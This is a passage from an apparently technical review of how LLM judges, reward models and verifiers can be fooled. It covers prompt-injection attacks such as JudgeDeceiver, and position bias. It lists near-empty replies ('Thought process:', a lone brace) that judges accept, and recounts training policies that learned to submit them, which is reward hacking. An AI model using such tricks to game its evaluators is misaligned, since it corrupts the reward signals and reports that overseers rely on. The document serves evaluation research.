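Pointwise success is easy to achieve, because any positive adjusted difference counts. In another set of results, for translations written by Qwen2.5-7B, the universal-phrase attack of Raina, Liusie and Gales lowered the Qwen judge's average score by 0.94 points out of 10, the opposite of what an attacker seeking a higher grade would want. The attack still counted as a success on 80% of the items, because the quality scores fell even more relative to their scale, by about 0.25 on average, which made most of the adjusted differences positive.

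The adjustment treats a BLEURT score of 0.25 as equal to 2.5 points from the judge, but the two scales have no such fixed relation. The success rate also ignores the size of the difference, so a judge that is often slightly wrong can look worse than one that is sometimes badly wrong. In the study's later tests of ten judges, attacks on GPT-5 had an average pointwise success rate of 82.82%, but the average adjusted difference was 0.12, or just over one point out of ten. Attacks on JudgeLM-13B had a lower success rate, 62.26%, but a larger average difference, 0.17.

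The adjustment in the main translation results is also odd. The gap between the raw and adjusted differences should vary from attack to attack, because deleting a translation harms it more than adding a sentence does. But the gap is 0.26 for all 15 attacks on the judge OpenChat-3.5, and 0.08 for 14 of the 15 on Qwen-2.5. Taken literally, these figures mean that deleting the translation improved it. The researchers seem to have subtracted one average quality change per judge. In the results for translations written by Qwen2.5-7B, the adjustment is as expected, and deletion lowers the quality score by 0.385 for every judge. If the main results do contain an error, it probably makes their pointwise success rates too low, because it subtracts an improvement that some attacks can't have produced.

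Pairwise success has a different weakness: it has no clean baseline. It corresponds to the 42% in the invented example, where 18 of the 42 wins had nothing to do with the attack. This hardly matters for Llama-3.3-70B, which failed to choose the reference in only 4.22% of comparisons. That figure covers failures for any reason, so the attacks can't have flipped more of its verdicts than that.

The lack of a clean run matters much more for Mistral-7B. In a separate test of prompt templates, this judge failed to choose the reference translation in 37.50%, 40.83% and 42.50% of comparisons under three different attacks with a plain prompt. The similar rates could mean that the attacks are about equally strong, or that the judge often prefers the poor translation anyway. Without a clean run, nobody can tell whether Mistral-7B is the easiest of the five judges to attack or just the worst at judging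 translations. The template also had a large effect, since pretending that the grading was finished succeeded in 37.50% of comparisons with the plain prompt and 96.25% with a more detailed one.

Thirty items is also a small sample. The 3.33% for deletion is two verdicts out of 60, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%, even if we treat the two orders of each pair as independent. Chance could easily explain the difference between the average pairwise rates of Qwen-2.5 (17.78%) and OpenChat-3.5 (17.67%), but not the difference between 3.33% and 100%. In the later version of the study, which has 600 translation items, Li and colleagues again found that attacks succeed less often in comparisons than on single scores.

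The gap is therefore real, but much of it probably comes from how success is defined. Suppose an attack raises a deleted answer's score from 2 to 6 while the reference answer has a 9. The attack succeeds pointwise, but the reference still wins the comparison. Even if a judge's scores and comparisons agreed perfectly, attacks on it could have 100% pointwise success and 0% pairwise success. To find out whether comparisons are harder to manipulate than scores, researchers need to apply the same criterion to both, such as whether the attacked answer gets a higher score than its rival.

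### Are comparisons harder to fool?

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used such a criterion and got the opposite result. The study first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and the judge graded the pair again. A verdict counted as flipped if the rewritten answer now won, either in a direct comparison that combined the results from both answer orders or by getting the higher score on a scale from 1 to 7. About 35% of verdicts flipped in direct comparisons, compared with 9% when the answers were scored separately.

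Llama-3.3-70B was a judge in both studies. Attacks succeeded in 4.22% of its comparisons in the tests by Li and colleagues, while Tripathi and colleagues flipped an average of 37.8%. The edits Tripathi and colleagues made were much milder than an instruction to ignore the context, so attack strength is unlikely to explain the difference. It is probably due to the gap in quality between the answers being compared. RobustJudge compares a deliberately poor answer with a reference answer, so an attack has to overcome a large gap. In MT-Bench, both answers come from models trying to answer well, so a small change in style can be enough to reverse a close verdict.

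A judge's verdicts are also least reliable when the answers are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, yet it still named winners in direct comparisons, and often changed its choice when asked again. Scoring answers separately can hide small differences. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs that followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style, the two answers got identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Separate scores may therefore be robust partly because their scale is coarse, which also makes them worse at detecting small but real improvements.

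The 35% figure also has a weakness, because MT-Bench has no exact check of quality and the study took the judge's first verdict as its baseline without verifying it. Some of the rewritten answers may have been better than the originals, and some flips may have corrected a mistake. This problem affects the comparison between 35% and 9% less, because both forms of grading used the same rewritten answers.

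Other experiments give mixed results on whether comparing answers or scoring them separately is more resistant to attack. Raina, Liusie and Gales measured both by average rank and found comparison far more resistant to their phrases. But the null model did well under both. Zheng and colleagues adapted it to two other benchmarks, and it got an 83.0% win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the judge compares answers, and an average score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer separately.

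Comparing two answers seems to protect a judge when the attacked answer is plainly worse than its rival and the attack only makes it look somewhat better. The protection is much weaker when the answers are close in quality, or when the attack confuses the judge about what it is comparing. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the answers were in quality. A team testing a leaderboard should use pairs as close as those the leaderboard will contain.

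### Flips in reward models

Comparing a reward model's scores for two answers also produces a verdict. The simplest flip occurs when a manipulated answer scores higher than the original, even though the manipulation did not improve it. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and y′ is the manipulated version, the condition is r(x, y′) > r(x, y). Any increase meets this condition, however small, just as any positive difference counts in RobustJudge. The failure is much more serious if the manipulation made the answer worse.

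Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, set a higher bar by bringing in a better answer. Let y₊ be the answer that people preferred and y₋ the one they rejected, and suppose the reward model originally ranks them correctly. A manipulated version of the rejected answer, y₋′, succeeds if

$$r(x, y_-') > r(x, y_+)$$

Unlike a rise in points, this condition doesn't depend on the reward model's scale, so developers can compare flip rates between reward models. Pathmanathan and Huang also count the opposite failure, in which a harmless change to the preferred answer makes it score below the rejected one. In training, this failure would teach the policy to avoid good answers, though it doesn't directly help an attacker.

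Both conditions assume that the altered answer still belongs on the same side, so that a rejected answer has not become a good one. Pathmanathan and Huang check this with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, so their reference labels come from other judges. When they looked for failures to use as new training data, they started with the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. Under the training formula for reward models, those are the pairs in which the preferred answer has the largest lead, so a flip there reverses a large lead rather than a narrow one.

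*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the labelling problem by changing both answers in the same way. Putting quotation marks around an answer might justify a slightly lower score, but if both answers get them, the better one should stay ahead. It measures the drop in ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. For a reward model trained in the standard way, accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 86.6% to 65.9% on average across the changes tested.

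This drop of 20.7 percentage points is a net figure, like the 22-point rise in the invented example. At least 20.7 of every 100 verdicts went from right to wrong, and the number is higher if any went from wrong to right. Of the verdicts that were right at first, at least 24% became wrong.

In RewardBench's maths problems, the right solution always gave its final answer in a box, while the wrong one put it under a heading. One of Wu and colleagues' changes swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. On the pairs whose ranking flipped, the reward model had been relying on the box to pick the right solution.

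## Does the verdict hold when the two answers swap places?

Swap consistency measures how often a judge that compares two answers in one prompt picks the same answer in both orders. Order can change this kind of judge's verdict, but it doesn't affect how a reward model ranks answers if the model scores them one at a time. Measuring swap consistency takes only one extra call per pair and no reference label. If the verdict reverses, the judge was wrong in at least one order, whichever answer is better.

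### Four outcomes of a swap

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries, showing them each pair in both orders. Four language models had written the summaries from 200 Guardian science articles. Each summary was kept to about a tenth of its article's length to limit the effect of length on the verdicts. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

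If the judge may also call a tie, there are four possible outcomes: the same answer wins in both orders, the same position wins in both orders (a strict reversal, in which each answer wins once), the judge calls a tie in only one order, or it calls a tie in both. The table shows how often each happened with GPT-5-mini when the article came before the summaries.

| Outcome over both orders | Winner required | Tie allowed | Tie allowed, with notes and separate criteria |
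|---|---|---|---|
| Same summary wins | 72.9% | 48.2% | 14.9% |
| Strict reversal | 27.1% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Tie in one order only | n/a | 26.4% | 14.9% |
| Tie in both orders | n/a | 12.6% | 66.9% |

Allowing ties more than halved the strict reversals, but total disagreement between the two orders rose from 27.1% to 39.2% because the judge often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. In the last column, the judge first wrote notes on each summary separately, then compared the two on four criteria, including fluency and informativeness. With the article first, three of the four judges showed less disagreement under this method than when they had to pick a winner, but GPT-4o-mini showed more (36.0% against 28.0%). GPT-5-mini was one of the three, but two thirds of its outcomes were ties in both orders.

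Whether the last method improved consistency therefore depends on how we count those ties. Consistency was 73% when the judge had to pick a winner. It rose to 82% if those ties count as consistent, but fell to 15% if only a repeated winner counts. A judge that called every pair a tie would get 100% by the first count and 0% by the second, so Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting the share of repeated winners next to the disagreement rate.

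Requiring a winner hides the ties, so it doesn't solve the problem. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot reveal how often the evaluator would have called a tie. A split of 60% to 40% could come from an evaluator that would never call a tie, or from one that would call half the pairs ties and divide the rest 30% to 20%.

### Reversals and average bias

The swap test became common after Lianmin Zheng and others used it in the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later separated three properties. Repetition stability is how reliably a judge repeats its verdict when given the same prompt again. Position consistency is how reliably it picks the same answer after a swap. Preference fairness is whether its reversals favour one position or divide evenly between the two. In more than 150,000 evaluations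 by 15 judges, the study found that chance could not explain the position bias. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt's parts.

Direction needs its own measure because reversals can cancel. Let f₁ be the share of pairs in which the first position wins both times, and f₂ the share in which the second position does. If there are no ties, the first position's share of all wins is

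$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}$$

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and the article placed first, f₁ was 52.25% and f₂ was 1.00%, so the first position won 75.6% of the time. A judge with 20% for both would give each position half the wins and so look unbiased on average, although 40% of its verdicts would reverse when the answers swapped places.

The direction of position bias can also change with the layout of the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues moved the article after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1's f₁ dropped to 7.17% and its f₂ rose to 25.50%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction for position bias estimated with one layout may therefore increase the bias with another.

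### Repeating a verdict is not the same as keeping it after a swap

A judge that always picks the first answer will repeat its verdict when given the same prompt again, but reverse it when the answers swap places. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder version of this in a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same MT-Bench comparisons repeatedly, its agreement with itself was 0.992 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), the highest of the 17 judges tested this way. Yet its position bias of 0.192 was also the highest in the study. Its verdict changed with the order on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 36.7% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers.

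The 0.192 is hard to interpret. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half. Without ties, the formula above limits that distance to half the flip rate of 18.9%, which is less than 0.10. The published figure may be the whole gap between the two positions' shares of wins, or ties may have affected it. The flip rates are enough to show the problem with Qwen 3 8B.

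A low average position bias can hide many changed verdicts. Minimax M2.7's bias was only 0.020, about a tenth of Qwen's, but its verdict changed on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, almost as often as Qwen's. It also had the lowest agreement with itself, 0.888, so some of those changes were probably random.

Zarei and colleagues measured variation between identical calls and the effect of order on the same pairs of summaries. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls but reversed 45% to 47% of them when the summaries swapped places, so almost all its reversals came from the order. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% between identical calls and reversed 21% to 26% after a swap, so more than half of its reversals could be ordinary variation between calls.

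### Why close pairs reverse more often

Zhang and colleagues model a verdict as the sum of a preference for one answer and a preference for one position. Let θ be the strength of the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and β its preference for whatever comes first. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are then

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

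with A first and with B first. A single order gives only the sum of θ and β, so a strong preference for A looks the same as a strong preference for the first position. With both orders, adding the equations isolates θ and subtracting them isolates β. If the judge always names the answer it is more likely to pick, its verdict reverses whenever β is larger than θ in absolute value. A judge with a small position bias will therefore keep its verdict on clear cases and reverse it on close ones.

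In their test on 1,000 pairs of SummEval summaries, the estimated β was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative β means the judge favors the second position. If two summaries are equally good and ties are excluded, these estimates put the odds of the judge picking the second one at about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1, respectively. The same bias appears in the raw counts, where Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first position in both orders on one.

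When Zhang and colleagues swapped the two answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 of the 1,000 pairs, counting pairs it called a tie in only one order. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the same model changed its verdict on only 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and Zhang and colleagues told the judge to output only a single letter. Whatever caused the difference, swap consistency measured with one prompt and one task is a poor guide to the same model's consistency on other tasks or with other prompts.

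Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges are less consistent when the answers are close in quality. They had 13 judges compare pairs of answers in both orders, using six answers to each of 650 questions. They counted a mismatch whenever the two verdicts differed, including when only one was a tie. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. From the easy set to the hard set, the mismatch rate rose from 7.2% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, and from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. The hard set is closer to training, where a judge often compares answers from a single policy.

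Human graders had mismatch rates of 14.5% and 33.2% on a sample of the same questions. But different people judged the two orders, so these rates include ordinary disagreement between graders and don't measure how much the order affects any one grader.

### Consistent and fooled

None of these tests involves an attack, and a judge's swap consistency doesn't show how easily an attack can fool it. Suppose an attacker modifies the worse answer in each of 100 pairs. Without the attack, Judge X picks the better answer every time. With the attack, it picks the worse answer in both orders on 90 pairs and the better answer in both orders on the other 10. Judge X is therefore consistent on all 100 pairs, even though the attack fools it on 90. Judge Y always picks the first answer, so it is consistent on none of the pairs, but the attack changes none of its choices.

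| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency under attack | 100% | 0% |
| Worse answer wins without the attack, average of both orders | 0% | 50% |
| Worse answer wins with the attack, average of both orders | 90% | 50% |
| Worse answer wins in both orders with the attack | 90% | 0% |

Judge X always gives the same verdict when the answers swap places, yet the attack almost always fools it. Judge Y is useless as a judge, but the attack adds nothing to its errors. Swap consistency measures a kind of reliability, which a strong attack can increase by making the judge pick the attacked answer in either position.

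There is some evidence that consistent judges are harder to fool. Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between their 13 judges' mismatch rates on the easy set and the same judges' error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with a worse one written to look appealing. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that reverses its verdict is wrong in one of the two orders. More capable models also probably do better on both tests. The correlation is a reason to avoid very inconsistent judges, but it doesn't rule out a judge X, since LLMBar's answers are not optimised against any particular judge.

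### Attacks that work from both positions

A more useful way to measure an attack is to test its success with the answers in both orders. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced JudgeDeceiver, an attack that adds optimised text to one answer, and reported three rates. The attack success rate is how often the attacked answer wins, averaged over both orders. Positional attack consistency is the share of pairs in which it wins in both orders. The baseline success rate is how often the same answer wins without the added text, averaged over both orders.

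The experiments used 20 questions from MT-Bench and LLMBar, with 50 rival answers to each. The judges, Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5, are small and long out of date, so the differences between the success rates now matter more than the rates themselves. If every pair is judged once in each order, the average success rate equals the share of pairs won in both positions plus half the share won in only one. The last column below is calculated from this formula.

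| Attack on Mistral-7B | Average success | Wins in both positions | Wins in one position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeDeceiver, LLMBar questions | 93.2% | 86.6% | 13.2% |
| Search method adapted from jailbreaks, MT-Bench questions | 38.0% | 8.6% | 58.8% |
| Handwritten sentence, LLMBar questions | 18.8% | 0.2% | 37.2% |

JudgeDeceiver usually worked whether the attacked answer came first or second. The handwritten sentence, which praised the answer it was attached to, almost never worked in both positions. Nearly all its successes depended on the order, so a study that tested only one order could have reported a success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 37.4%.

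Subtracting the baseline makes the sentence's estimated effect even smaller. Without any attack, Mistral-7B picked the right answer in 85.7% of the LLMBar comparisons, so the answer chosen for the attack was already winning up to 14.3% of them. The sentence may have added as little as 4.5 percentage points. On one LLMBar question the baseline was 50%, which is what judge Y would produce.

This baseline is an average over both orders, so it can't be compared directly with positional attack consistency. A baseline of 14.3% could mean that the answer wins in both orders on 14.3% of pairs, or that it wins in only one order on 28.6% of pairs and never wins in both. To measure how many wins in both orders an attack adds, researchers need to count how many occur without it.

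### When to run the swap test

Researchers who report a verdict flip rate should first run the clean comparisons in both orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed its verdict on 53% of pairs when the answers swapped places. On those pairs, the answer chosen for the attack already wins in one order, so the attack can flip the verdict only in the other. It helps to report these pairs separately from those with a stable clean verdict. If the better answer wins in both orders without the attack and the attacked answer wins in both with it, position bias is unlikely to explain the flip.

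Swap consistency also matters when a policy trains on pairwise verdicts and its answer always takes the same position. If the judge were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the prompt that Zhang and colleagues used, the summary shown second would have won at least 79% of their comparisons, whichever of the two it was. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer wins, so training would do little to discourage the policy's bad answers.

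When the policy's answer is always in the same position, training can also reinforce a weak attack that works there, even though the policy doesn't choose the position. If all the handwritten sentence's one-position wins came from that position, it would succeed 37.4% of the time. Randomizing the order would halve this to 18.8%, and rewarding only answers that win in both orders would reduce it to 0.2%.

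## How often does a judge accept a wrong answer?

When a judge accepts or rejects answers one at a time, an attacker wants it to accept a wrong answer. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It depends only on the judge and on which wrong answers the researchers chose, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

### Four rates with the same name

Researchers can test how often a judge accepts honest mistakes, such as an answer of 380 when the correct sum is 400. In one test included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to competition problems from MATH-500, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

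They can also submit one fixed string, such as the word "Solution", in reply to every problem. The string solves none of the problems, so every acceptance is an error and nobody has to label anything. Over n problems, the false-acceptance rate of a string s is

$$\text{FAR}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[J(q_i, a_i^*, s) = \text{YES}]$$

where J is the judge's verdict, qᵢ is a question and aᵢ\* is its reference solution.

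Most studies try several strings and report the average of their rates, the highest rate, or both. The average can be low even when the highest rate is very high. Zhao and colleagues tried ten near-empty replies on General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, using 933 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. It accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the problems and a single blank space on 50.5%, but no other reply on more than 5.7%. The average over the ten is 14.7%. Adding ten more replies that never worked would have halved the average to 7.4% and left the highest rate at 87.0%.

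The worst case matters more than the average in training, because nothing in training makes a policy spread its outputs evenly over a list of test strings. Averages over smaller families of similar strings can also hide the worst case. Lyu and colleagues found single strings whose rates differed from their family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

### Ten near-empty replies

Four of the ten replies are a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six are words or phrases that could open a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" and the word "solution" in four languages. Zhao and colleagues sent all ten to 12 judges for every problem in five test sets, about 18,000 problems in all. The sets cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH and AIME) and general questions (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning). Every judge had the correct answer in its prompt.

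The table gives the average and worst rates for nine of the judges over the 50 combinations of reply and test set. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Average rate | Worst rate | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.15% |
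| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.00% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.65% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.70% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% |

General-Verifier accepts wrong answers less often than Qwen2.5-7B on average, but its worst-case rate is much higher. Accuracy on ordinary answers does not predict this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are almost equally accurate, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepts two thirds of the near-empty replies and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none.

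The choice of problems can also reverse the ranking of two judges. On GSM8K, o1 accepted 17.6% of the replies on average and Claude 4 Sonnet only 4.7%, but on AIME, o1 accepted 0.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 28.2%. A developer who tested on only one set would have picked the judge that did worse on the other.

The prompt affects the false-acceptance rate even more. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, so that the judge saw only the reply and the reference solution, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. They suspect that large models tend to solve the problem themselves and then check the reference solution against their own, ignoring the reply. Removing the question helped much less on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, and answers to many general questions are hard to grade without the question. Asking the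 judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. A false-acceptance rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a report that names only the model is incomplete.

Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose judges in the table, but some still have the weakness. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of maths problems. It almost never accepted the other 13 strings they tested, so its average across all 14 was about 6%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems.

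Zhao and colleagues gave 5,000 new questions to the policy from the training run that collapsed with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy replied "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them, and nearly all its other replies were similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of the replies, none of which contained an answer, so the exploitation rate was also about 90%. That is well above the judge's 66.8% average over the ten strings and close to its worst case.

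### Training a judge to reject them

Zhao and colleagues then trained their own judges. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 wrong ones, each consisting of only the first sentence of a solution by GPT-4o-mini. Such a sentence typically states only what the problem asks for. They kept the ten test replies out of the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to produce Master-RM-7B. A 32-billion-parameter version had an average rate of 0.8% and a worst rate of 5.4%.

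Most of the fall in the average from 12.6% to 0.1% happened without the 20,000 extra examples. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 answers, already averaged 1.1%. That drop came from either ordinary grading data or the different prompt that these trained judges use. The extra examples cut the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. The judge trained on them agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did (0.90 compared with 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so it didn't achieve the low rate by rejecting everything.

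These tests used fixed replies of roughly the kind the training had targeted. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody in the study trained a policy against the new judges. Doing so might have revealed other weaknesses.

### A more accurate verifier that was easier to fool

Training a judge on graded answers doesn't always make it harder to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to be more accurate, but a policy then learned to fool it.

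They first tested three rule-based verifiers, which are programs that compare final answers by fixed rules, on maths answers from a strong open model. About 99% or more of the answers these programs accepted were right. But the programs rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average, often because of notation. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers.

The 99% is precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and high precision doesn't guarantee a low false-acceptance rate. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a verifier accepts 85 of the right answers and one of the ten wrong ones. Its precision is 98.8%, but its false-acceptance rate is 10%. Precision is high on a strong model's answers partly because few of them are wrong.

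Huang and colleagues had a language model re-examine every answer the rules rejected, to recover the right ones. When a small reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) did this, the policy averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when it trained on the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On the rejected answers, this raised its precision from 68% to 73% and the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%.

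Those figures suggested that the fine-tuned verifier would provide the better training reward. Training looked normal for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, which graded samples of the policy's answers as an outside check, marked fewer and fewer of them correct. The policy had begun to submit either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only an opening brace. In its reasoning, the verifier treated the brace as a set containing 0.3, in effect copying the missing number from the answer key, and accepted it as equivalent to 0.3.

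The best version of the policy from this run scored 55.6%, barely better than after training with the rules alone. The damage was greater on science questions. On a graduate-level test, the policy scored 36.4% before training, 41.4% after training with the rules, and 35.9% after training with the fine-tuned verifier.

Huang and colleagues next built a test from 13 kinds of attack, including empty symbols, random characters, claims of authority and text made to look like a system message. For each kind, they submitted a randomly chosen example as the answer to each of 471 problems. These are some of the false-acceptance rates before and after fine-tuning.

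| Kind of attack | Original model | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Text posing as a system message | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| Claim of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Random characters | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 12.3% | 18.8% |

The rate rose for 11 of the 13 kinds. It fell by half for random characters, yet these were one of the two patterns the policy exploited in training. A developer comparing the two columns would have thought this weakness was disappearing.

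However, the comparison is flawed because Huang and colleagues included the question in their prompt for the fine-tuned verifier but not in their prompt for untrained models. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that including the question can greatly raise the rate, so some of the increase from 12.3% to 18.8% may come from the prompt. The collapse in training is solid evidence that greater accuracy did not protect this verifier, but the table doesn't show how much of the weakness the fine-tuning caused.

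Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of the empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' test, but 77% to 87% of the punctuation marks that Zhao and colleagues submitted on MATH. The problems and symbols differed somewhat, but a more likely explanation for the gap is that Huang and colleagues omitted the question, told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, and let it reason before giving a verdict.

Two versions of xVerify, a verifier trained to give verdicts without written reasoning, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the attacks on average. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the larger version, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts at every check up to step 550. They argue that a verifier that writes out its reasoning is easier to attack because the attack can influence that reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose judges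 in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered only YES or NO, and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of the near-empty replies. It probably matters more that xVerify was trained to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Wrong answers generated by a program

A fixed list contains only the inputs its authors thought of or came across. Zhao and colleagues easily extended their own list by searching about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to three of their English replies. One new phrase, "Let's do this step by step", fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of GSM8K problems, close to the original reply's 53.6%. Inputs that researchers find by searching against a judge generally fool it more often than those on a fixed list, so the worst rate on a fixed list is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

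Fuzzing produces wrong answers in bulk. Software testers use it to feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied the method to verifiers before any training. It starts from tasks with known solutions and alters answers systematically, for example by adding a contradictory final answer or leaving the answer unmarked. The kind of alteration determines whether the result is right or wrong, so each case has a label from the start. A lenient verifier and a strict one then grade every case. Any case that only the lenient verifier accepts is a possible exploit, and the kind of alteration points to the bug.

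Suppose a lenient verifier accepts a response if the first number in it matches the key. If the question asks for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers, which is 400, the verifier would accept a response that mentions 400 first but gives 380 as its final answer. A strict verifier would check only the marked final answer and reject the response.

Ray wrote lenient verifiers with typical bugs of this sort for maths answers, structured commands to software tools, and short programs. They accepted 83.2% of the wrong maths answers, 86.9% of the wrong commands and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Because Ray planted the bugs, the high rates show that fuzzing can find such bugs but don't show that real verifiers are this bad.

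In maths, the lenient verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. When the strict checks were added one at a time, requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, checking for contradictory answers left it at 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. The contradiction check may still be useful, because the generated cases may not have included a wrong answer that only it would catch.

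Ray also tested existing open-source tools on smaller sets of cases.

| Tool | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cases the tool could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Final-answer checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | no right answers tested | 0 of 80 |

In all ten of math-verify's errors, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a properly marked final answer. It accepted every such case and no other wrong answers, so its 17% average again combines a rate of 100% with rates of zero. Ray regards this as a difference in rules more than a defect, because a designer might be happy to accept such answers.

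The false-acceptance rate of zero for jsonschema means very little, because the tool could not read any of the 80 cases and so never judged their content. Ray therefore recommends reporting the false-acceptance rate alongside the number of cases a verifier could read and the number it accepted.

Even when a verifier reads every case, a rate of zero applies only to the cases generated. If 120 wrong answers drawn at random from some source produce no false acceptances, the true rate for that source is below about 2.5% with 95% confidence (three divided by the number of cases). But the source here is the fuzzing program, and a policy may make mistakes that the program never generates. The test puts no upper limit on how often the verifier accepts those mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a real maths checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more. A fuzzer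 that used only small numbers could run a million cases without finding that bug. The strict verifier can also be wrong, and if it shares a bug with the lenient one, comparing the two won't reveal it.

### Right answers, reference labels and the choice of wrong answers

The false-acceptance rate is only useful next to the share of right answers that the judge rejects, because a judge that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero. In one of the tests that Gupta and Joshi survey, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, accepted fewer of Zhao and colleagues' near-empty replies than any larger model in the family, but its agreement with human graders was only 0.10. Zhao and colleagues think that it mostly compares the surface of the text and rejects anything that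 looks different.

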